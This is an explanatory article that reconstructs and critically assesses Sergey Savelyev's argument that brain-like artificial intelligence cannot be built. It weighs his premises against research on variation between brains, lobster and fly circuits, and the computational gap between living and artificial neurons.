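# Sergey Savelyev's argument that brain-like artificial intelligence cannot be built

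## Who is Sergey Savelyev, and what does he claim about artificial intelligence?

Sergey Vyacheslavovich Savelyev (born in Moscow on 7 March 1959) is a Russian biologist who works on brain morphology, the study of the brain's form and structure from whole regions down to cells. He also gives public lectures and writes popular books about the brain and human behaviour. Outside his field, he is known as a sceptic about artificial intelligence (AI). The position attributed to him is that true AI, a machine that thinks as a human does, is impossible, and that the threat from AI is a myth.

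AI is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that take intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Most of the leading systems today are neural networks, which consist of many artificial neurons. An artificial neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Its inventors loosely based it on nerve cells, so an anatomist's view of the comparison is relevant.

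Readers need three anatomical terms to follow his argument. A neuron is a cell that receives, processes and sends electrical and chemical signals. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A cortical area is a patch of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that differs from neighbouring patches in how its cells are arranged and usually in what it does.

### Career and research

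Savelyev graduated from the biology and chemistry faculty of a Moscow teacher-training institute and worked at the Brain Institute of the USSR Academy of Medical Sciences. In 1984 he moved to the Institute of Human Morphology, also in Moscow, where he mainly studied how the nervous system forms in the embryo and how its development goes wrong. His specialist books include a stereoscopic atlas of the human brain (1996), an account of the stages of embryonic brain development (2002), a second brain atlas (2005) and a monograph on embryonic disorders of the nervous system (2007). He also headed a group that studied the brain of a mammoth in 2013 and led an experiment on geckos aboard a Russian research satellite in 2014.

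He still publishes in his original field. In *Morphogenetic Activity of Human Brain Neuroepithelium During Early Neurulation*, Savelyev, Proshchina and colleagues (2025) examined 18 human embryos from women who had died in accidents. The article went online in October 2025 and is in the first 2026 issue of the Russian journal *Morphology*. They studied the neural plate, the flat sheet of cells that rolls up into a tube and becomes the brain and spinal cord. Most earlier researchers had worked from thin slices of embryos without seeing the outer shape. Savelyev's group photographed each embryo whole under a microscope before slicing it, and saw folds at the head end of the plate that do not show up in the slices. They estimate that these folds vanish after a few hours.

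The group suggests that the folds may help give cells information about their position in the future brain, but says the folds' role is not fully clear. The timetable is measured in hours but based on only eighteen embryos, each fixed at a single moment, and the group calls for studies of more embryos. The article is careful descriptive anatomy, and the group identifies its guesses as such, but the work has no bearing on AI.

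Savelyev's popular books include *Variability and Genius* (2012), *Cerebral Sorting* (2016) and *The Poverty of the Brain*, first published in Russian in 2014 and revised several times since. In the last of these, cited here in its Bulgarian translation, *Нищетата на мозъка* (Savelyev, 2023), he argues that people greatly overrate their own minds. He describes human intelligence as a recent, weak addition to ape instincts, and says most people use very little of it.

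He sorts the brain's limits into two groups. Some come from primate physiology and apply to the whole species, such as the brain's need for food and oxygen, and the instincts and hormones that drive much of behaviour. Others differ from person to person. He attributes these to "artificial selection", his term for early human communities favouring members who could share food and live peacefully with strangers. He writes that this selection worked very fast, and that the downside of its speed is enormous variability between individuals.

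In the preface, Savelyev also describes his reflections as a strictly personal view and says he does not claim that they are universal or absolutely reliable. The chapters that follow contain few such reservations.

### Cerebral sorting

Savelyev is best known in Russia for a proposal he calls cerebral sorting. Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia with an admiring entry on him, defines it as a method of analysing a person's capacities from their brain structures, using a high-resolution scanner that does not yet exist. He reasons that people differ in the size and cell structure of their cortical areas and of the regions beneath the cortex, and that these differences determine what each person can do well. A sufficiently detailed scan of a living brain would therefore reveal that person's talents.

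Savelyev thinks existing scanners are inadequate for this purpose. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood flow and oxygen where neurons are active, and positron emission tomography (PET) follows a short-lived radioactive tracer to the same places. He writes that neither method allows for differences between people's blood vessels, so a local change may reflect those vessels and not the activity of the neurons. He also writes that nobody has scanned living people and then compared the results with the cell structure of the same brains after death. He concludes, as a criticism, that fMRI and PET have the same scientific value as the intelligence quotient. His point about blood vessels is fair, but it is a reason to correct the measurements, not to reject both methods.

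Savelyev's own evidence for the link between anatomy and ability can be much weaker than the evidence he rejects. In *The Poverty of the Brain*, he cites a comparison, published by the anatomist B. K. Gindtse in 1925, of the brains of the mathematician Pavel Nekrasov and a former coachman. The surface area of the blood vessels differed almost tenfold. Savelyev attributes this to a lifetime of thinking in one man and mental idleness in the other. But the comparison covers only two brains, and the men may have differed from birth, or in their diet or illnesses.

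Cerebral sorting is relevant to AI because it commits Savelyev to the view that a person's talents depend on the fine structure of their brain. If that is right, a machine without any such structure seems unlikely to have those talents.

### The argument against true AI

In the opening chapter of *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev mentions AI while discussing why adults cannot replace lost neurons. He writes that searching for neurons that reproduce, trying to repair the brain with stem cells, and creating artificial intelligence all require minimal knowledge and a belief in miracles.

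His reason is that neurons cannot work alone. Each one needs glial cells, support cells which insulate it, feed it and help shield it from the body's immune system. Anyone who "recreated" neurons would therefore have to supply tens or hundreds of these cells as well. Even that would be useless without a network of fine blood vessels and a separate flow of the fluid that keeps the brain's salts in balance. He ends by dismissing projects for "neuroelectronic" computing systems as abstract.

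This argument has some force as an objection to expecting a few neurons grown in a dish to work like a piece of brain. But Savelyev mentions AI only in passing. A program running on a silicon chip has no cells to feed, and he does not explain in this passage why it would need blood vessels. He needs a further argument to get from the biology to the conclusion that brain-like AI cannot be built.

The numbered argument below is an attempt to reconstruct Savelyev's case, which he does not set out in this form in the book. Each step appears in the strongest version that his printed remarks allow.

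1. Human brains differ too much from one another. Savelyev holds that every person has an individual set of limits, which depends on structural variability (differences between individuals in the size, shape and cell structure of brain regions). An engineer who wanted to copy "the human brain" would then have no single design to copy.

2. Artificial neurons are unlike living ones. A living neuron depends on its support cells, its blood supply and the fluid around it, and it keeps making and losing connections. An artificial neuron is a short piece of arithmetic that shares little with it except the name.

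3. The brain is more than a computing device. Savelyev writes that stimulant drugs only make the brain run faster through solutions it already has, which reduces it to "a primitive computer", whereas creative thought requires the growth of new connections. He also holds that behaviour comes out of a conflict between reason and the older system of instincts and hormones, and a machine that only calculates would have no such conflict.

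4. Nobody knows how thinking arises from brain structure. If that is so, the builders of AI are trying to reproduce something for which they have no plan. They could not tell which features of the brain to keep and which to leave out.

5. Therefore true AI is impossible. A machine may calculate quickly and usefully, but it will not think.

6. Therefore the threat from AI is a myth. People who fear a thinking machine are afraid of something that cannot exist.

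Savelyev's own words support the first and third of these steps well. For the second, he describes at length what living neurons need, but the comparison with artificial ones extends what he says. The closest he comes to the fourth is a comment in the preface that knowledge of the brain's shortcomings is limited and unsystematic, which is a narrower claim. He weakens the fourth step later in the book, where he states that the making and breaking of connections between neurons is the basis of memory and thinking, which is at least the outline of an explanation.

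The sixth step is the least certain to reflect his views. Neither the preface nor the passage on AI discusses danger from machines. The passage also doesn't mention language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, so it doesn't show what he thinks of them.

### Two meanings of "true AI"

Whether Savelyev is right depends on which of two things he means by a machine that "thinks as a human does."

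He may mean brain-like AI, a machine that reproduces how the brain works and not only what it can do. A detailed simulation of a person's neurons and their connections would be an attempt at this, but a chess program would not, however well it played, because it doesn't choose its moves the way a brain does.

Or he may mean human-level ability, which is performing a task as well as skilled people do, by whatever mechanism. By this test, a translation program has human-level ability if its translations are as good as a professional's.

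Savelyev's remarks support two readings. The passage about support cells and blood vessels concerns the rebuilding of living tissue, and reads most naturally as an objection to brain-like AI. The remark about the "primitive computer" is a claim about ability, because it implies that a machine which only runs through existing options will seldom produce anything new.

The first two premises apply mainly to brain-like AI. To turn them into an argument about what AI can do, Savelyev would have to show that only a system that works like a brain can get the brain's results. The step from 5 to 6 also depends on defining AI by its abilities, because a machine could do harm without resembling a brain.

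It is also unclear how capable a machine would have to be for Savelyev to count it as true AI. *The Poverty of the Brain* argues that ordinary human thinking is poor and that creative thought is rare. If he is right, matching most people at most tasks should be easier than is commonly supposed. He could reply that by thinking he means creative thinking. True AI would then have to equal the few people who, by his own account, think creatively at all, which is a much more demanding standard than "as a human does" suggests.

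### His standing among scientists

Specialists have heavily criticized Savelyev's popular work, accusing him of factual errors and unsound conclusions. The anthropologist Stanislav Drobyshevsky and the science journalist Alexander Sokolov wrote a long and very negative review of his 2010 book on the origin of the human brain. The review appeared on Antropogenez.ru, a Russian popular-science site about human evolution that Sokolov edits.

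*The Poverty of the Brain* has similar problems. Savelyev says there are between 10 and 1,300 glial cells for every neuron, but cell counts put the average across the whole human brain at about one. This error does not affect his point that neurons need support cells. He also says that neuron production is complete at birth, and treats claims to the contrary as deception. But the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, keeps adding neurons during infancy, and researchers still disagree about whether the adult hippocampus, a region important for memory, does so too.

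In 2018 he also received a Russian mock prize for pseudoscience, the title of "Honorary Academician" of VRAL, an acronym that spells the Russian word for "lied". The prize is part of a series of public events called "Scientists against Myths". According to vechnayamolodost.ru's *Finalists of the LIAR 2020*, the 2020 winner was an anti-vaccination author, and one of the runners-up had made a television programme about a flat Earth.

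None of this settles whether his argument about AI is sound. The review is about a book on human evolution, and a satirical prize is a judgement on a person's public output, not an analysis of any particular claim. An author can be careless about glial cells and still be right that brains vary or that artificial neurons are crude. Others can check these premises without relying on his word.

His credentials do not settle it either. Decades of work on brain anatomy give him some authority on how brains differ and what living neurons require, but no authority on what computers can be made to do, which is the subject of both his conclusions. Of the four premises, the one about differences between brains is closest to his expertise.

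## Do differences between human brains prevent anyone from building an artificial one?

Savelyev's first premise is that human brains have no common design. He writes in *Cerebral Sorting* that no two people are the same, and that their brains differ far more than their bodies. He thinks this variation began among early primates, when food was plentiful enough for animals with odd brains to survive and competition for mates rewarded original behaviour. In his view, artificial selection in human communities then added to it.

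Savelyev says that parts of the brain vary far more from person to person than the rest of the body does. Adult height runs from about 100 to 250 centimetres, which he expresses as variability of 250%, and he says the internal organs vary about as much. A normal brain weighs from 800 or 900 grams to 2,300 grams. Within the brain, he puts variability as high as 369% for structures beneath the cortex and 4,131% for cortical areas and their subdivisions. By his way of counting, 4,131% means that the largest example of a cortical area is about 41 times the size of the smallest. He adds that some subdivisions of the frontal and parietal lobes are present in some people and missing in others. If bodies varied as much as brains, he writes, a person might have one leg and six eyes and stand 65 to 70 metres tall.

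### How much do brains differ?

Anatomists agree with Savelyev that brains vary and that single areas vary much more than whole brains. BioNumbers' *Degree of variability in macroscopic sizes of brain and cortex* gives a range of 15–20% above and below the mean for the size of the brain, the cortex and individual neurons, based on 1987 work by the anatomist H. Haug.

The most careful measurements of single areas come from a group at the Research Centre Jülich in Germany, where Katrin Amunts and Karl Zilles developed a way to find the borders between areas by computer instead of by eye. The group slices donated brains into thin sections and stains the cell bodies. A computer then measures how densely the cells are packed at each depth of the cortex and marks a border wherever that pattern changes more than chance would explain.

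Ruland, Sigl and colleagues (2025), in *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas*, applied this method to the premotor cortex, a strip of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare movements, in ten brains. One area averaged 1,752 cubic millimetres in the right hemisphere, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 879. Across all seven areas and both hemispheres, the standard deviation was between about 26% and 52% of the mean. The small area of the insula described in *Logical negation mapped onto the brain* falls within that range, with a standard deviation of about 35% of the mean.

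In a sample of ten, a spread like this normally means that the largest example is several times the size of the smallest. That is a big difference, but far less than Savelyev's 41 times. His figure may still be correct as an extreme, because he quotes the maximum for any area or subdivision, and a maximum grows as anatomists examine more brains and divide them more finely. But it is a poor guide to how much two ordinary people differ.

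His claim about missing areas is harder to check. Ruland and colleagues found all seven areas in all ten brains, and the four lower ones followed the same order from top to bottom. Ten brains are too few to rule out a rare absence, and Savelyev may have smaller subdivisions in mind. But anatomists have long disagreed about where areas begin and end. Earlier maps divided this same strip into one, four, six or seven areas. Amunts, Schleicher and colleagues (1999), in *Broca's region revisited*, noted that published sizes for two areas involved in speech also differ considerably, perhaps partly because observers drew the borders differently. Where Savelyev gives his figures, he refers to autopsy material but does not say how the borders were drawn. Some of his 4,131% could therefore come from disagreement between anatomists, or from one anatomist drawing borders inconsistently.

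The amount of variation also depends on the region. *Cytoarchitecture, intersubject variability, and 3D mapping of four new areas* (Bruno, Bludau and colleagues, 2022) reports considerable differences in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. *Cytoarchitectonic parcellation and functional characterization of four new areas* reports less variation in a region involved in navigation than in the speech region.

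Savelyev's explanation for the variation, which relies on human society, is weaker than his observation that brains vary. *Structural Variability Across the Primate Brain* compares brain scans of humans and macaque monkeys, and finds the monkey brain about as variable overall, though in a different pattern, even though macaques have never lived in human communities. Savelyev could answer that he dates the beginnings of variability to before humans, but then human society explains less of it than *The Poverty of the Brain* suggests. The scans are not detailed enough to show cells, so they do not test his most extreme figures.

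### The trouble with an average brain

Variation on this scale is a problem for anyone who wants to model "the human brain". Neuroscientists usually deal with individual differences by averaging. The Jülich group, for example, combines its ten brains into a map that shows how likely a given area is to be found at each point. The map helps surgeons and researchers locate an area, but it doesn't show any one person's brain.

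Averaging can also hide what individual brains do. Katsnelson (2019) reported in *Brain scans from one person build reliable map of brain activity* that scanning one person during many tasks gives a more accurate picture than averaging many people during one task.

A more serious difficulty is that the average of several working systems may not work, even when each system is just a computer model of a single neuron. Researchers collected many versions of a model neuron that fired exactly one spike at the peak of each slow wave of voltage. The versions had different settings for the channels that let electric current through the cell's membrane. A model neuron built from the average of those settings fired three spikes per wave. Averaging can fail this way because the settings that work may form a curve, and the average of points on a curve can lie off it, just as the centre of a ring lies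 in the hole.

Savelyev has a good case against building a brain from averages. An engineer who used the typical size of each area, the typical number of connections and the typical strength of each synapse could end up with a combination that no living person has and that does not work.

Someone who wanted to build a brain would need only one design that works, not an average of many, and every thinking person has such a design. Cars differ too, and an engineer can copy a van or a sports car even though nobody could drive an average of the two.

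The size of the variation also counts against Savelyev's conclusion, because larger differences mean that a wider range of brains is capable of human thought. If a cortical area can be 41 times larger in one person than in another, and both can talk, plan and remember, then those abilities do not depend on that area having a particular size.

Savelyev believes that few people think creatively and that their talents come from unusual brain structures, so he could reply that most brains would be poor models and the builder would have to find a rare good one. That would make the job harder, but the builder would still need only one design. This reply also fits badly with his proposal for cerebral sorting. If scans could reveal talent as reliably as that proposal requires, an engineer could use them to learn which structures to copy.

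### Millions of versions of a lobster circuit

Nobody can change the settings of a human brain one at a time to see whether it can still think, but researchers can do something similar with small circuits. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a group of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm in the lobster's stomach, to find out how precisely each part of the circuit has to be set for the rhythm to be right.

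Their computer model reduced the circuit to three neurons. One was a pacemaker that represented three cells in the animal, and the other two, LP and PY, fired after it. All the connections were inhibitory, which means that a neuron's signal suppresses activity in the cell that receives it. When the pacemaker fires a burst, it silences the other two. Once the burst ends, they rebound and fire, LP first and then PY, and the cycle starts again.

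The group then varied everything it could. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gives 150 combinations of neurons. Seven synapses linked the cells. Four of them could take any of five strengths and the three leading to PY could take any of six, from no connection at all to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell almost at a fixed voltage. The total number of circuits was therefore

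5⁴ × 6³ × 150 = 20,250,000.

They simulated every one, and about 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. The group then applied a much stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. It measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and accepted a circuit only if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

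Those circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to maximum strength. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal. Even when Prinz and colleagues selected groups of circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the full range.

These results support the idea that different brains can do the same thing by different means. They also show that a builder could not choose the parts at random, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test. The parts had to suit one another, so that a change in one made up for a change elsewhere. An animal can make such adjustments as it develops. An engineer would have to copy one animal's settings as a set or tune the circuit until it worked.

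In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how real nervous systems are built. Their doubt is reasonable, because a circuit that works on a computer may never occur in a lobster. The model also left out two types of cell and treated each neuron as a single compartment without branches. Prinz and colleagues did not test whether their circuits would keep working when hormones and other chemicals changed their activity, as happens in the animal, and they acknowledged that this test might rule out many of the circuits.

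Later models have refined the result without overturning it. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which uses simpler model neurons, circuits with closely matched rhythms still differed widely, with seven of their 15 settings covering more than 94% of the permitted range.

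The lobster model shows that a nervous system can tolerate large differences in its parts, but human thought is very different from the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. The pyloric rhythm is a single repeated pattern, and researchers can list the criteria for a correct one. No such list exists for thinking, and a more complicated task might leave fewer settings that work. The fact that people think despite the differences between their brains is still better evidence that thinking tolerates such variation.

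### Comparing the wiring of two flies

Researchers can test this on real brains in fruit flies, whose wiring they have mapped synapse by synapse. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared two of these maps, or connectomes. One covers all 139,255 neurons in one female fly's brain, and the other covers roughly half the brain of a second female. They sorted the neurons into types and checked whether a connection between two types in one fly also existed in the other.

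Only 53% of the connections in the partial map turned up in the complete one. Between the two sides of the same brain, the figure was about 60%. The two halves of a fly's brain therefore differ from each other almost as much as the brains of two flies do, although both halves do much the same work. This makes the 53% figure weaker support for Savelyev than it first seems.

Most of the mismatches were weak connections. Connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. They made up only 16% of connections but contained about 79% of all synapses. Their strength was less predictable than their presence. A connection with 30 synapses in the partial map had 29 on average in the complete one, but a quarter of such connections had fewer than 13. Some of this variation is error in the maps. Schlegel and colleagues estimated that 65% of the variation in strength between the two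 sides was within the range that technical faults alone could produce.

They also found the kind of compensation that the lobster model predicts. The flies differed by about 30% in their number of Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells. The fly brain appears to compensate by adjusting how much excitatory input it supplies, while keeping the balance between excitation and inhibition the same.

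Fly brains may be more alike than human brains. Many fly neurons belong to types with just one cell on each side of the brain, and researchers can find the same cell in another fly. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so the equivalent figures for humans are unknown and could well be lower.

### Copying a person or building a thinker

Variability between brains is a serious obstacle to copying a particular person. The copy could not be based on someone else's wiring or on an average of many people's, because the weak and variable connections may be part of what makes one person different from another. It would also be hard to tell whether the copy was accurate. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits that seem identical in their normal activity can turn out to be different when something disturbs them. A copy might pass for the original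 in everyday conversation but react differently to a shock or a sleepless night.

Simulating a human brain is easier if it doesn't have to match a particular person's, but variability still causes problems. Researchers gather measurements from many brains, and those from different people may not fit together. They would have to take as much data as possible from one brain and adjust the rest until the simulation worked. Savelyev is right that this is difficult, but his figures give no reason to think it is impossible.

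Differences between human brains hardly matter for a machine that thinks without copying a brain, because its builders don't need to know whose cortex to imitate. To rule out such a machine, Savelyev has to show that thinking depends on something all living brains share and no computer can have.

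## Are living neurons and brains too unlike computers to be imitated?

Every thinking brain consists of living cells, and no ordinary computer does. Savelyev's second and third premises both rest on that difference.

Written out, the arithmetic of an artificial neuron is:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each x is an input, and each weight w sets how much that input counts. The bias b raises or lowers the total. A common function f leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit has inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −0.1 and the output is zero. The negative weight therefore works like an inhibitory synapse.

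The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University in Russia, told the state outlet RT in September 2026 that the best-performing networks have little in common with the structure of the brain. Savelyev's second premise is therefore not eccentric.

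### What a living neuron adds

A living neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that do some of the processing before anything reaches the cell body. This lets one cell do things that one artificial neuron cannot, such as respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. To respond to each input alone, an artificial neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. To stay silent when both inputs are off, it needs b ≤ 0. Together, these conditions give w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the neuron also responds when both inputs are on.

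Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describe human cells in which a single dendrite fires when only one of two groups of inputs is active, but not when both are. Three artificial neurons can do the same. One responds to the first input minus the second, another to the second minus the first, and the third adds their outputs.

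The formula also leaves out timing. A signal arriving at a living neuron fades over milliseconds and combines with others that arrive before it has gone. In the doctoral thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), the neuroscientist David Beniaguev analysed a simulated dendrite with nine synapses. The dendrite's effect on the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses became active, for instance from the tip inwards or from the cell body outwards.

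Living neurons also respond to neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how groups of cells behave over seconds or minutes. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine that he would have no idea where to put them in a neural network. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University is more hopeful and thinks programmers can represent what the molecules do without any chemistry. In preliminary work in 2024, his group found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

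The glial cells that Savelyev emphasises matter here only if they change the signals themselves. If they do, a faithful model would have to include that effect, but not the feeding and cleaning that glia also do.

The common contrast between neurons with graded signals and artificial units that are only on or off is out of date. Cobb points to a maggot neuron that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches. The switch of 1943 could not grade its output this way, but the unit in the example above can.

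### How many artificial neurons does it take to imitate a living one?

Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the gap in a 2021 paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, which forms a chapter of the thesis. They started from a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. The simulation reproduces the shape of the dendrites and the currents through the cell's membrane by solving thousands of equations. They fed it random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained artificial networks on the results to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire.

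They first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A single artificial unit could reproduce it. Reproducing the detailed cell took a network of five to eight layers. The main version had seven layers of 128 channels each (units that the network applies afresh at every moment) and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given one moment when the cell fired and another when it did not, this network assigned a higher probability of firing to the correct moment about 99% of the time.

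Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, so neighbouring synapses can strengthen one another's effects. Without these receptors in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The experiment supports the claim that artificial neurons are much simpler than living ones, because the main network used 896 channels to imitate one cell. It also suggests that the gap can be bridged, because each channel is a simple unit of weighted sums and the cell's behaviour required no new kind of component. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation, partly because it could use graphics chips.

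Imitating a whole brain this way would take a lot of computation. The human cortex alone has about 16 billion neurons. At 896 channels each, imitating them all would take about 14 trillion channels, updated every millisecond, while the brain runs on about 20 watts. Human neurons may require even more computation than this estimate. Shapira and colleagues report that, at every depth tested, networks reproduced a human neuron less accurately than a rat one, although deeper networks did better on both.

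The 2021 result is narrower than the general rule Quanta Magazine draws from it, that matching one biological neuron takes five to eight layers. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulation of one type of cell, not a living cell, so their network could not have captured anything the simulation leaves out. The simulated cell's connections also stayed fixed, so the network didn't have to imitate learning. However, they call their network an upper bound, since a smaller one they did not find might do as well.

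Living neurons may also use less of this complexity than they could. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested how well the simple formula describes cells recorded in living animals. For each cell, he found the other neurons whose activity best predicted its own and combined their activity in a weighted sum. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, this sum explained over 90% of the variability in a typical cell's activity. It explained 91% in the mouse visual cortex, but only 62% in a roundworm.

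This doesn't show that the cells are simple. The recordings rarely show which neurons are connected, and one neuron's activity can predict another's firing without causing it if both receive similar signals. The hippocampal data also came in steps of 30 milliseconds, which would hide much of the fine timing that Beniaguev and colleagues had to reproduce. Both results could be right if neurons can do complicated processing but much of their everyday activity looks simple from outside. Modellers of large groups of neurons often rely on such simplicity. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) describes single neurons as complex but treats simple on-off units as a useful approximation.

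Making artificial neurons more complex can reduce the number of units an engineer needs. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) gives a comparison in which three subunits modelled on dendrites could reach the accuracy of forty simple units with fixed random settings. Engineers can also keep the units simple and use a larger network to reproduce the same interactions.

Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether it is better to use many simple units or fewer complex ones. They built networks from neuron-like units with adjustable amounts of internal memory, and trained them to add two spoken digits or to predict the next character of a Wikipedia text. For a fixed total of adjustable numbers, the best design lay between many very simple units and a few very complex ones. When they quadrupled that total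 on the text task, the best design went from 512 units with 15 memory elements each to 1,024 units with 25 each. The usual simple artificial neuron may therefore be inefficient. But performance also improved when they only added more units, so networks of simpler units did not reach a limit at the sizes tested.

### Does creative thought need new connections?

Savelyev himself contrasts brains with computers in how they find new ideas. His remark in *The Poverty of the Brain* about a "primitive computer" is based on the time neurons need to grow new connections. He writes that stimulants can't shorten that time, so they only speed up the search through existing solutions, as in a game of chess. A completely new solution may still turn up, but no more often than usual.

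He writes that a neuron normally forms two or three synapses a day, whether its owner is working or resting, and that prolonged mental effort can raise the number to four or five. He concludes that steady work is better than brainstorming. Ten office workers who brainstorm for five hours, he writes, form half as many new connections as one idler who spends fifty hours on a sofa. But the ten workers also spend fifty hours in total, so at equal rates of growth they would form as many connections as the idler, and he does not explain the difference.

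Neuroscientists agree that learning involves physical changes to synapses, but growing new ones is only part of it. Beniaguev distinguishes changes in the strength of existing synapses from the growth and removal of synapses. A cortical neuron has roughly 10,000 inputs, and about 100,000 other nerve fibres pass close enough for it to connect to. Only about one in ten of its synapses has a substantial effect on the cell body. Beniaguev suggests that growth may determine which 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates connect to the neuron, and changes in strength may then determine which thousand or so of those have a substantial effect. If so, a neuron could use many new combinations of inputs without growing new synapses.

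Training an artificial network does something similar with numbers. The weights usually start at random values. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the desired one, uses a method called backpropagation to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The wiring stays fixed, but a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection. When training moves a weight from 0 to 0.3, the unit begins to respond to an input that it previously ignored, as if it had grown a synapse. Builders can also provide many more possible connections than the finished network will use.

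The brain may not learn by backpropagation. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, it is an open question how neurons could carry it out. Even so, networks trained to recognise images or to navigate develop units that respond like neurons in the brain areas for those tasks. So a different learning process can produce some of the same results.

Savelyev's argument is stronger when applied to a network after training. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while it answers, so by his standard it can only search among solutions it already has. But people solve unfamiliar puzzles in a minute or two, and an average neuron forming two or three synapses a day would form none in that time. He could answer that the whole cortex would form several hundred thousand synapses every second, but most would have nothing to do with the puzzle, and an idle brain forms them too. The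 person more likely combines existing knowledge in a new way, which a network with fixed weights can also do.

Brains and AI systems differ more clearly in how they learn over a lifetime. Takaki Komiyama of the University of California San Diego points out, in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), that brains are good at learning new things without losing old ones, whereas many specialised AI systems forget their original task when they learn another. This supports Savelyev's view that today's networks don't learn as brains do, but it doesn't show that new ideas require living tissue.

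### Hormones, drives and a body

The third premise, that the brain is more than a computing device, could mean that the brain also runs a body and serves its needs, that a computed imitation of a brain would not be conscious, or that no computer can calculate what a brain does. People who accept one of these claims need not accept the others.

Savelyev argues that the brain serves the body. He points to hormones, instincts and digestion, and calls people slaves of their digestion. He also writes that the nervous system of the digestive tract would be larger than the brain if it could be separated out. It has far fewer neurons, a few hundred million against the brain's 86 billion, but it does influence mood and appetite.

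Several of the neuroscientists interviewed by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a research institute in London, think that AI lacks something of this kind. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London said that mice and crows have goals of their own, while computers only execute algorithms that people run. Kishore Kuchibhotla of Johns Hopkins University said that brains learn through movement, and that AI tasks rarely involve movement. Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University thinks that a model trained only on text or images misses how the senses fit together. He also said that people need far less data than AI to learn a language.

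Together these remarks make a reasonable case that a body helps an animal learn efficiently and gives it something to learn for, but they don't show that a machine cannot have these advantages. Gallego himself suggested that a system in a realistic digital world might need goals and surroundings but no body. Engineers can supply both, for example by letting a program try out actions and strengthening those that score well. They can also give a robot touch sensors and make a low battery override its other tasks, much as hunger does in an animal.

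It is debatable whether a low battery amounts to a real drive. The question matters for brain-like AI, which would have to reproduce the brain's hormones and instincts or something very close to them, but it matters less for human-level ability. Jianhua Cang of the University of Virginia compared AI to an aeroplane, which carries heavy loads between continents without flying the way a bird does. The comparison shows that a different mechanism can sometimes do the same job, though not that one exists for every human ability. Komiyama's group found striking similarities between a mouse's brain as it learned a task and an AI agent trained on a very similar one, which is more direct evidence that brains and AI have something in common.

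### Would a computed brain be conscious?

Jaan Aru, who studies natural and artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu in Estonia, makes a more radical case for the importance of biology. According to The Transmitter's *Modern AI is simply no match for the complexity likely required*, Aru argues that the brain processes signals at every scale at once, from molecules to neurons to whole brain areas. These processes affect one another, and he holds that they are inseparable from the material that carries them out. A program, by contrast, can move from one chip to another without changing what it calculates. Aru thinks the chance that a current AI model has anything like consciousness is close to zero. He says such models lack, for example, a particular way of combining signals in dendrites, and loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

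Someone could reply that a simulation can include these features. Beniaguev and colleagues' network already reproduces the effect of a neuron's dendrites on its firing, and a larger model could add the loops. Aru would presumably answer that such a model keeps the results but discards the material. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the dispute depends on whether consciousness requires a particular material, as rain does, or only the right calculation. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and the only systems that everyone accepts as conscious are living ones. The brain features that accompany consciousness in people may be necessary for it, or may just be the way evolution happened to produce it.

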